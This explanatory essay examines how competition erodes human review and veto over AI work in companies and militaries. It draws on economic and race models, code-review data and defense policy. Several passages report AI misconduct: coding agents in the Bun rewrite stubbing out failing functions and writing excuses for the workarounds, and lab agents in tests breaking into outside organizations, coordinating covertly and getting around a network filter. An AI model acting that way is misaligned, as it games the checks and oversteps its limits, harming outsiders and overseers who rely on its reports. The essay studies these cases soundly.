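Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a reason to expect more firms to face this choice. In their model, every task has a *cost to automate* and a *cost to verify*. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what a firm pays for a human expert to establish that the result is sound:

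cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome. It belongs in the formula because someone remains responsible for any undetected error until then, even if reading the plan took only an hour. With the same expert, checking a plan whose results take a year costs 365 times as much as checking a price change whose results arrive the next day. A more experienced expert can foresee more of the outcome but earns a higher wage, so hiring one may not save money.

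A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the task if the cost fits within its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. Tasks therefore fall into four kinds, according to whether the firm automates them and whether it can afford to verify them.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
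| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A firm that vetoes strategies its overseers cannot understand stays out of the runaway risk zone. Its rivals may enter, because deploying unverified AI systems can be "privately rational", as Catalini and colleagues put it. A rival that does so bets that its own share of the loss from a possible failure will be smaller than the cost of verification, and leaves the rest of the risk to others. The chain that bears 20 units of a 100-unit loss makes the same calculation. It has even less reason to veto a plan than to check it, because a veto also means giving up the plan.

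In the model, the resulting harm is proportional to the amount of work AI agents do, multiplied by the share nobody has reliably verified and by how far the agents have departed from what people want. For example, if agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 60 percent of it, and a tenth of the rest goes against what people want, 40 units are harmful. If people can verify only 20 percent, 80 units are harmful.

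Catalini and colleagues predict that the share of AI systems' work that people can verify will shrink. People become experts by doing routine work, so if AI systems take over that work, there will be fewer experts. Experts who correct AI systems also produce data that developers can use to automate more of the experts' work. Firms may try to save money by having one AI system verify another, but two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors, leaving them in work that appears verified.

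If this is right, *τ* will not stay at 3 percent, because each year a vetoing firm will turn down more of what its rivals do. Suppose *τ* starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point a year while *h* stays at 5 percent. The vetoing group's expected lead grows for four years, then shrinks, and is gone after eight. But *h* would probably rise too, since firms without a veto would rely on more and more unchecked work.

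Catalini and colleagues present a theoretical model and do not estimate its costs from data. They point out that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the model, but customers may instead have adopted these products first because they were what the systems did best.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that people can safely use a system they do not understand if they can verify what it produces, such as the predicted shape of a folded protein. By this standard, the supermarket's pricing plan is a problem because its results take a year to arrive. If the managers could reliably see those results within a week, the plan could move into the model's safe zone without anyone understanding it better.

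### Races in which each side cuts its precautions

A rival's rule has so far been fixed in advance. In a race, each side adjusts its precautions to what it expects of the other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this for teams competing to develop the first powerful AI system. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
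2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as planned. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.
5. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

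Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader once losing is worth as much as winning, which happens when

*s* = Δ / *e*

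With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 and still win, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases. The last three columns give the probability of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know about capabilities.

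| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | They know nothing | They know their own | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in most cases, and less enmity between teams makes it less likely. A higher *µ* also reduces the risk, because differences in capability then matter more than whatever a team can gain by cutting precautions. Surprisingly, information increases the risk, because a team that knows its own capability is low, or that a rival is close, has an extra reason to take risks. Teams without any of this information still cut their precautions if *µ* is smaller than the number of teams multiplied by the enmity, but in every row of the table they are less likely to cause a disaster than better-informed teams.

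In this model, no outcome is worse for a team than a disaster, and outsiders bear none of the harm. The teams still cut their precautions, so a race can weaken oversight even without external losses. However, the model has only one prize and one round, so it fits a contest for a patent or an exclusive contract better than competition between supermarkets, where the second-place chain still sells groceries every day.

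Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competitors buy safety as well as give it up. Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety, which they measure as the odds that it avoids a disaster, is

safety = *A* · (computing power spent on safety)^α / (performance)^θ

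Here *A* is a constant, α measures how strongly safety responds to spending, and θ is the "safety tax". If θ is high, every gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. If it is zero or negative, performance and safety do not conflict.

Performance responds to computing power in a similar way, with strength β. When competitors are alike, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each competitor doubles its spending on both performance and safety. Each competitor's odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 percent if θ is 2, but rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. The value of θ probably differs from one industry to the next, so cheaper computing could improve safety in some industries and reduce it in others.

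Jensen and colleagues also examine the effects of subsidizing one competitor's computing power. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured competitor can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely if it helps a lagging competitor catch up and the safety tax is high, because both sides put less effort into safety when the race is closer. Subsidizing a competitor that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe. An investor who gives a struggling vetoing firm just enough money to stay in the race could therefore weaken oversight across the industry.

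They could not prove these results mathematically, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them. The result about large subsidies also requires the prize to be fixed. If better performance is rewarded even without rivals, a firm far in the lead may still cut its precautions.

### When a vetoing firm survives

A large lead gives the leader more time before a rival overtakes it, both in the two race models and in the growth model. A chain that is 30 percent larger than its nearest rival and loses 3 percentage points of growth a year stays ahead for almost nine years. During that time the rival may fail, or the chain may find a cheaper way to check its plans.

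A company in a protected market may not need a lead over rivals. If a water company has the only licence in its region, a veto may reduce its profit but cannot make it lose customers to rivals. Its owners may still press it to drop the veto, since the lost profit is theirs.

Some buyers will pay for assurance. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe, so there is little or no safety tax in that market. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work if they have reliable evidence of who or what produced it and who approved it. If a veto attracted enough customers to add two percentage points to a firm's growth, *τ* would fall from 3 percent to 1, and the veto would raise the firm's expected share whenever *h* was above 1 percent. But buyers would have to notice the veto and care about it, and a shopper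 choosing between two tins of tomatoes cannot tell which chain's managers understood its pricing plan.

Liability can bring the firm's interests closer to everyone else's. In the example, the firm would prefer to keep the veto only if a court or an insurer raised its share of each loss from 20 percent to more than 26 percent. In Catalini and colleagues' model, liability raises the verification budget, so firms verify tasks they would otherwise have deployed unchecked. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so if its assets are worth 15 units, the threat of a 100-unit judgment deters it no more than the threat of a 15-unit one.

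Even without a law, fear of very bad outcomes, or of many systems failing together, may slow or stop the move to autonomous AI. Gwern concedes this in the essay but expects the pressure to continue.

A firm also loses no market share by keeping a veto if all its rivals must keep the same one, although all of them then give up some good plans. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop selection in this way. A rule requiring the veto would have to cover new and foreign firms, and Jensen and colleagues warn that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals.

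How much one exempt rival matters depends on *τ*. Suppose ten chains of equal size share a market and nine keep a veto. If the tenth never suffers a ruinous failure, its share grows in ten years from 10 percent to 13 percent when *τ* is 3 percent, and to 45 percent when *τ* is 20 percent.

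## Pressure on human review in companies

Software companies provide the best evidence on whether firms loosen human review when it costs them, because they record who checked each change to their code. Traditionally, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads and can reject before it becomes part of the product. At some companies AI agents now write most of the changes, so a colleague who rejects one is usually vetoing an AI system on a small scale.

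A company might give up this veto because review takes too long or costs too much in salaries, or because the reviewers cannot understand the work. Only in the last case are the changes illegible. A company with slow reviewers can hire more of them or show them only the risky changes, but neither step helps if nobody can judge a change however long they study it.

### A mandate to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the code per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests involved AI, and the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21.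 The paper's main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, with other changes at the company accounting for the rest of the increase.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table shows what the rounded figures imply for every 100 pull requests the company handled at the start.

| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
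|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold. The share of pull requests checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

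Keeping the old rate of human review would have meant reviewing 276 changes instead of 211. The 31 percent increase would have been a real burden on people whose load had already doubled, but it was feasible.

Lack of time explains the shift better than lack of money. The company put no limit on its AI budget, and its spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by routing work past its human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster.

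Reviewers may also have found AI-written changes harder to follow. After the mandate, these changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author, and they drew slightly more comments. But they did not go through more rounds of revision, and developers may have used AI for work that was already difficult.

In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 84.3 percent of frequent users of generative AI said it had not reduced their review time. One complained that the work of figuring out what AI-written code does falls unfairly on reviewers. This is weak evidence that the code is illegible, because reviewers who complain of extra effort can presumably still understand it in the end.

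Lighter human review caused no visible damage at the company. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These measures would miss undiscovered defects or code that was slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, so other companies may gain less from AI for the same reduction in review.

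### Companies that stopped requiring a human reviewer

Some companies have made the change policy. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, which provides tools for building websites, changed the rules for one of its largest codebases. Before that, the average pull request waited 29 hours to be merged, although reviewers approved more than half without a comment and 18 percent in under five minutes.

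An AI classifier now sorts changes by the damage they could do. Changes to payments, security or customer data still need a human reviewer, but changes to styling or documentation usually do not. The average wait has fallen to 10.9 hours.

Vercel reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of 513 that people reviewed. This does not show that skipping review is safer. If the unreviewed changes had the same reversal rate as the reviewed ones, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no reversals. Engineers could also request a review for any change, so the more doubtful changes may have ended up in the reviewed group. Vercel ran the experiment with its own AI products, so it has an interest in the outcome.

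If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a five-minute approval costs about $8, while the classifier does its part for about 5 cents. The day-long wait was a larger burden than the salary cost. The changes were also easy to understand, such as a new colour for a button. Vercel gave up its veto over work that people could easily judge and kept it where mistakes would be serious.

The remaining human reviews may have improved. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to about 5, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. The classifier's warnings could have prompted some of those concerns. Even so, a person approved the only change that caused an incident and had to be reverted, after the classifier had marked it as high-risk.

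Rootly, which sells software for managing technical incidents, has dropped its rule that every code change must be small. Small changes are easier to read, but AI agents now write most of the company's code. According to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026), Rootly now considers how much damage a change could do and how easily its engineers could undo it, neither of which requires anyone to understand the whole change.

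At another company, an AI tool's approval is now enough for any merge. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a consultant who works with the team regrets this because reviewing was a good way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system. If other programmers also learn this way, a company that drops review because it is slow may find a few years later that its programmers no longer know the code well enough to follow a change, even when they have time to read it.

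StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to other companies' systems, has gone furthest in removing human review. In February 2026 three of its engineers described a "Software Factory" in which no person writes or reviews code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* explains that people write the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores, while agents do everything else. This is close to an AI-run organization, though only for producing software. A serious fault could expose StrongDM's customers to intruders, so those outside the firm might bear much of the loss.

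Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now capable enough to make traditional human review unnecessary for software quality. If he is right, competition has pushed these companies to give up a check that was no longer useful. The companies' own reports cannot settle whether he is right, because a company whose experiment went badly has less reason to publish it.

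### A million lines and one supervisor

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Until 2026, it consisted mostly of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising its translation into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

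The translation added about a million lines, which would have made a full human review too slow and too expensive. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $200,000, more than the translation's computing, which cost roughly $165,000 at list prices.

The change was complex but not illegible, in the terms used for the supermarket's plans. The new code followed the old so closely that a programmer who knew one could read the other, and Sumner compared many passages side by side.

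Two steps replaced a full human review. At least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each change before it went in. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner then merged the new version only after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they applied to both versions.

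Sumner mostly supervised the process. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and began writing suspiciously long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Anomaly-based detection works best in cases like this, where an odd sign reveals real drift and a mistaken rejection only means another attempt.

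The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. One appeared only in the version for users, because the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of that version. Sumner also lists 128 older faults that the new version fixes. About a month after the merge, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that relied on the translated program. Willison (2026), a programmer who found traces of the new code in his own copy, concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

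This is Sumner's own account of his employer's product, and there may be faults nobody has noticed. It is still good evidence that one person can supervise far more work than he can read, as long as there is an independent way to check the result. Bun had one because the old program already defined what the new one should do. The supermarket's managers have no such standard for a pricing plan meant to do something new.

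### Tighter checks at Amazon

Amazon's retail website suffered several serious outages in one week of March 2026. One lasted six hours and left millions of customers unable to check out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal note seen by the *Financial Times* listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of incidents. Amazon planned to give senior engineers a veto over such changes, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

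Amazon disputed much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. In Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*, the company blamed an engineer who had followed wrong advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

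Amazon seems to have tightened some checks. The same article mentions reports of "controlled friction", meaning extra checks on AI-assisted changes to critical parts of the site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary programme of stricter controls.

Amazon had a strong reason to act because a shop that cannot take payment loses sales immediately. A fault that slowly harmed its suppliers would have put less pressure on the company. Requiring more human approval also may not prevent this kind of failure, since a person could have refused the machine's advice but accepted it.

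### Review that fades without a decision

Human review can weaken even when nobody changes the rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills it requires. Overseers who approve one request after another stop reading closely. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice and no longer have a clear picture of what the system is doing. This leaves them poorly prepared to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

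Training can further weaken human review. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, agents learn from tired overseers' approvals to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Those plans get more approvals, which go back into the training data.

Tired overseers veto fewer good plans and fewer drifted ones, but for a while the firm would notice only that more good plans were getting through. Its output would rise, and its managers could believe that the veto was slowing the firm less when it had actually stopped working.

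Mitchell and colleagues present no new data and rely on research into older kinds of automation, studies of people who trust chatbots too much, and complaints from programmers who supervise agents. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of this evidence comes from tracking overseers of AI agents for months to see whether they catch fewer faults. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands did find a decline within a single session, which supports the claim about fatigue but not the one about lasting loss of skill.

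The evidence from software companies is also mixed. Silent approvals increased at the company with the mandate, as the argument predicts. But a reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment, and at Vercel reviewers raised more concerns once they had fewer changes to read. If tiredness is the main problem, giving reviewers fewer changes may solve much of it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a result, whereas someone overseeing an agent must follow a long plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since an overseer who has stopped reading closely will not read those closely either. That seems right for routine approvals, though a board considering one large plan may pay more attention.

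### The companies that build the systems

Many employers believe they cannot slow their use of AI alone. In *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026), Anna Tavis, a professor at New York University, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. She says it would be "basically surrender" for one company to freeze its use of AI by itself, but gives no figures for what that company would lose.

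Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for the effects of competition at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics or safety reviewers but they have little influence on its decisions. He reports signs of it at all four, including reviewers with only an advisory role, shorter timetables and responsibility scattered across departments.

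His evidence is weak. He chose companies with known controversies, so he was unlikely to find one where review had held up well. He worked alone from public documents, which seldom show whether a reviewer objected to a product and was overruled. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still took the case as support for his argument. He also did not compare these companies with similar ones under less competition, so he cannot separate the effects of competition from those of, say, a change of leadership. The concept is still useful because a company can formally retain a veto long after reviewers have stopped being able to use it.

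Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more direct evidence. The company dropped its pledge to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows the leading team to take more safety precautions. Anthropic gave up a promise about a future situation, so the change does not show how much a pause would have harmed the company.

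That summer, AI agents broke into outside organizations. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

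Anthropic had a similar problem. According to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In both cases outsiders suffered the break-in, and the consequences for the developers came later, mostly as delays.

Both companies then paused some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training of models for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted some security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around a network filter on 20 September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably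 stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no leading company would ever accept a delay. But most of the pauses followed break-ins or a clear failure of control, and none was a response to a promising plan that nobody could understand. The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. Both companies had incidents in the same summer, so each could slow down while a main rival was also in trouble. A company that paused alone, over a plan that merely looked strange, would find the delay much harder to justify to its investors.

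## Pressure on human approval in militaries

Armed forces have a stronger reason than companies to drop human approval, because their opponents plan around the delays it causes. If a headquarters needs twenty minutes to approve a strike on a missile launcher, the opponent can move its launchers every fifteen. The opponent can also send cheap decoys until the officers who must approve each shot fall behind. A company that pauses for approval when its rivals do not may lose customers, but those rivals seldom plan around its pauses.

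Militaries also learn less from results than companies do. Zalando could block its managers' price changes at random and compare profits, but an army cannot fight the same battle with and without the commander's veto. It has to rely on exercises and past wars, which may not resemble the next war.

Many military losses are permanent. If the new version of Bun had failed, its programmers could have gone back to the old one, but commanders cannot undo a strike on a hospital. Civilians and neighbouring countries would bear much of the harm, so the external loss is large. In the veto formula, this raises *L*, the loss from a drifted strategy, which favours keeping the veto. But *g*, the gain from a good strategy, also rises because a good plan may save a city, so high stakes alone do not show whether commanders should refuse plans they cannot follow.

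Secrecy adds to the pressure because armed forces hide how much they have delegated to machines, whereas a supermarket can see its rival's prices. As in the race models, generals who assume that an enemy has given up its precautions may give up their own, even if the enemy was just as careful as they were.

### Too fast to approve or too strange to judge

A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 15 kilometres away in 50 seconds. The officer on watch understands why the ship should shoot it down and, given an hour, could check the radar track, rule out an airliner and give the order, but may not have time to do all three in 50 seconds.

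Suppose that AI systems plan a three-month campaign. They propose leaving a bridge undefended, moving fuel away from the front and attacking first where the enemy is strongest. The commander has two weeks to study the plan, and her staff check every distance and fuel figure. But the case for the plan depends on how thousands of estimates of enemy behaviour combine, and even with another year she could not tell whether it is brilliant or reckless.

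Human approval in militaries comes under pressure when there is too little time to review a decision, and when reviewers cannot understand a plan even after long study. Nobody can reasonably insist on a long review during a missile attack, but that is no reason to approve a campaign plan that nobody understands after two weeks of study. Arguments for removing human approval sometimes move from the first case to the second. The two problems overlap when staff could understand a complex plan with enough time, but an opponent attacks before they finish checking it.

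The distinction also matters for the form of human control. A system with a *human in the loop* acts only after a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* recommends a human in the loop for decisions that could commit a country to a wider conflict, and a human on the loop where the pace of fighting matters more.

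An officer "in the loop" must approve a plan before it is carried out, so the plan is blocked if she cannot decide. If an armed force moves her "on the loop" to gain speed, plans go ahead unless she vetoes them. Plans she cannot understand well enough to judge, which used to be blocked by default, then go ahead by default, perhaps without anyone having decided that they should.

The Pentagon describes its current AI systems as having a human in the loop, but it expects to have "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Both descriptions come from targeting doctrine that it revised in April 2026 without announcing it, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026.

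### What the Air Force's planning experiments measured

The best published figures on AI-generated military plans come from short US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 where military staff and software companies built small programs for managing a battle.

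The second experiment took place later that year. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people.

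That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours, so she would have to work from a shortlist, which another program would probably draw up. Even if she kept her veto, the shortlist could leave out the plan she would have chosen. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* makes a similar point about command systems in general, that people increasingly judge what algorithms have already ranked.

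The third experiment compared whole plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems took less than a minute to produce plans that allowed for risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people took about 19 minutes. Assessors considered 97 percent of the best AI system's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's plans.

That comparison favours the machines because it sets the best system against typical human performance. The Air Force was also reporting on its own project. Even if 97 percent of the system's plans were workable, a staff that adopted one plan for each of 20 problems without checking them would have about a 46 percent chance of adopting at least one unworkable plan, if the failures were independent.

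Other tests went less well. In the second experiment, one program's recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time, although the Air Force believed that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. The officer in charge of the third said his team saw no hallucinations, in which an AI presents invented information as fact. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* found a conference speaker's account of the tests more measured than the "unbridled enthusiasm" of the press release about the second experiment. Subtle errors are a particular problem for human approval because a tired officer who would probably notice a tank column routed across a lake may still miss a fuel estimate that is 10 percent too low.

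All these figures measure speed and ordinary competence. The assessors could tell viable plans from unworkable ones, so they could understand the plans. The results don't show how often an AI system proposes a good plan that experts cannot judge, such as a military equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. If the assessors marked such plans as not viable, the experiments would have counted them as failures.

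The experiments suggest that an armed force could gain much of the available speed while still requiring its commander's approval. The table assumes that approval takes five minutes and that a mobile launcher stays in one place for ten minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. It uses the planning times from the third experiment, with one minute for the AI system.

| Who plans | Commander's approval | Total time | Chance that the launcher is still there |
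|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 9% |
| AI system | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 55% |
| AI system | None | 1 minute | 90% |

AI planning makes a strike in time about six times as likely, even if the commander still approves each strike. Dropping approval would raise the chance much further, and an officer who has just watched three launchers drive away will feel pressure to drop it. Dropping approval gains nothing against a fixed target such as a runway.

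### Would a force that waits for understanding lose?

The Pentagon put the case for speed most bluntly in an AI strategy signed on 9 January, declaring that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Much of the strategy is about adopting AI quickly, such as by deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. An armed force could meet that target and still take a week to approve a campaign plan.

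The targeting doctrine warns that the speed of fighting, together with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This warning is a forecast, and the strategy cites no battle or exercise in which a force lost because it waited for human understanding. The DASH results support the narrower claim that machines plan faster.

There is little evidence from combat. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran even after promising to replace it. This suggests the military found the system useful or hard to remove, but it doesn't show what more or less human review would have changed. Bloomberg's report also mentions a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but does not link it to AI. Neither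 report describes a commander following or refusing a plan she could not understand.

The opposing argument is that subordinates need to know a plan's purpose to keep it going when radios fail and senior officers die. If the commander cannot explain why a battalion should leave a bridge, its officers will not know whether to go back when the enemy does not appear where the plan predicted. An AI system could send new orders every minute, but only while communications last. A plan that officers do not understand might therefore work well if events follow the forecast but fail badly if they don't.

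Opaque plans may also be easier for an enemy to manipulate. If a commander knows that a plan depends on the enemy's reserves being in the north, she can send scouts to check. If the plan depends on a thousand weak signals, she has no obvious place to send them, and an enemy who has learned how the system reacts might change the whole plan with inflatable tanks and false radio traffic. Such tricks fool people too, and the doctrine expects AI to help expose them by comparing reports from several sources. Whether AI makes deception easier or harder overall would depend on how well the enemy knew the system. This reasoning is not based on evidence from combat.

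The most serious worry is unintended escalation, in which fighting starts or spreads although neither government wants it. In a crisis, ships and aircraft from both sides operate close together, and each side must distinguish attacks from collisions and lost pilots. Suppose each side faces 100 ambiguous incidents, and its systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly responding with force to each one. If nobody reviews the responses, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 18 percent. If officers on both sides stop four out of five mistakes, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one side has such officers, it is about 11 percent.

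One side's veto therefore also protects its opponent, which gets part of the benefit without any of the delay. As a result, each side has less reason to keep its veto than the two would have if they decided jointly.

Those numbers are only illustrative. Human approval can also make escalation more likely. Frightened officers sometimes see an attack where there is none, and if a ship's crew fail to stop a real missile in time, their government has a reason to retaliate. Robert F. Kennedy's warning about rushed decisions in the Cuban missile crisis supports deciding more slowly, but he was concerned about a lack of time, not about plans that leaders could not understand.

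### What American rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, an American policy organization, points out that the directive does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged and that it has been central to the American position at the UN.

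The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In the definitions quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets once someone has activated it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces receive them. They must approve a weapon again if substantial changes, such as new algorithms or different intended targets, take it outside what they approved.

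The directive makes an exception for cases that require speed. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks does not need this senior approval, as long as an operator supervises it and it aims at equipment such as missiles. This exception would cover the case of the officer with 50 seconds to act.

The directive also requires designers to use technologies and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" where the consequences of a failure warrant it, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily. But the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so a program that only writes campaign plans appears to be exempt. The department's broader ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and its methods, but a commander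 could have that and still not know why a particular plan should work. The clearest requirements for explanation therefore apply to weapons, whose individual actions are often easy to understand, and not to planning software, whose proposals overseers may be unable to understand.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg. That period ended in early September, but no revised directive seems to have appeared by the start of December.

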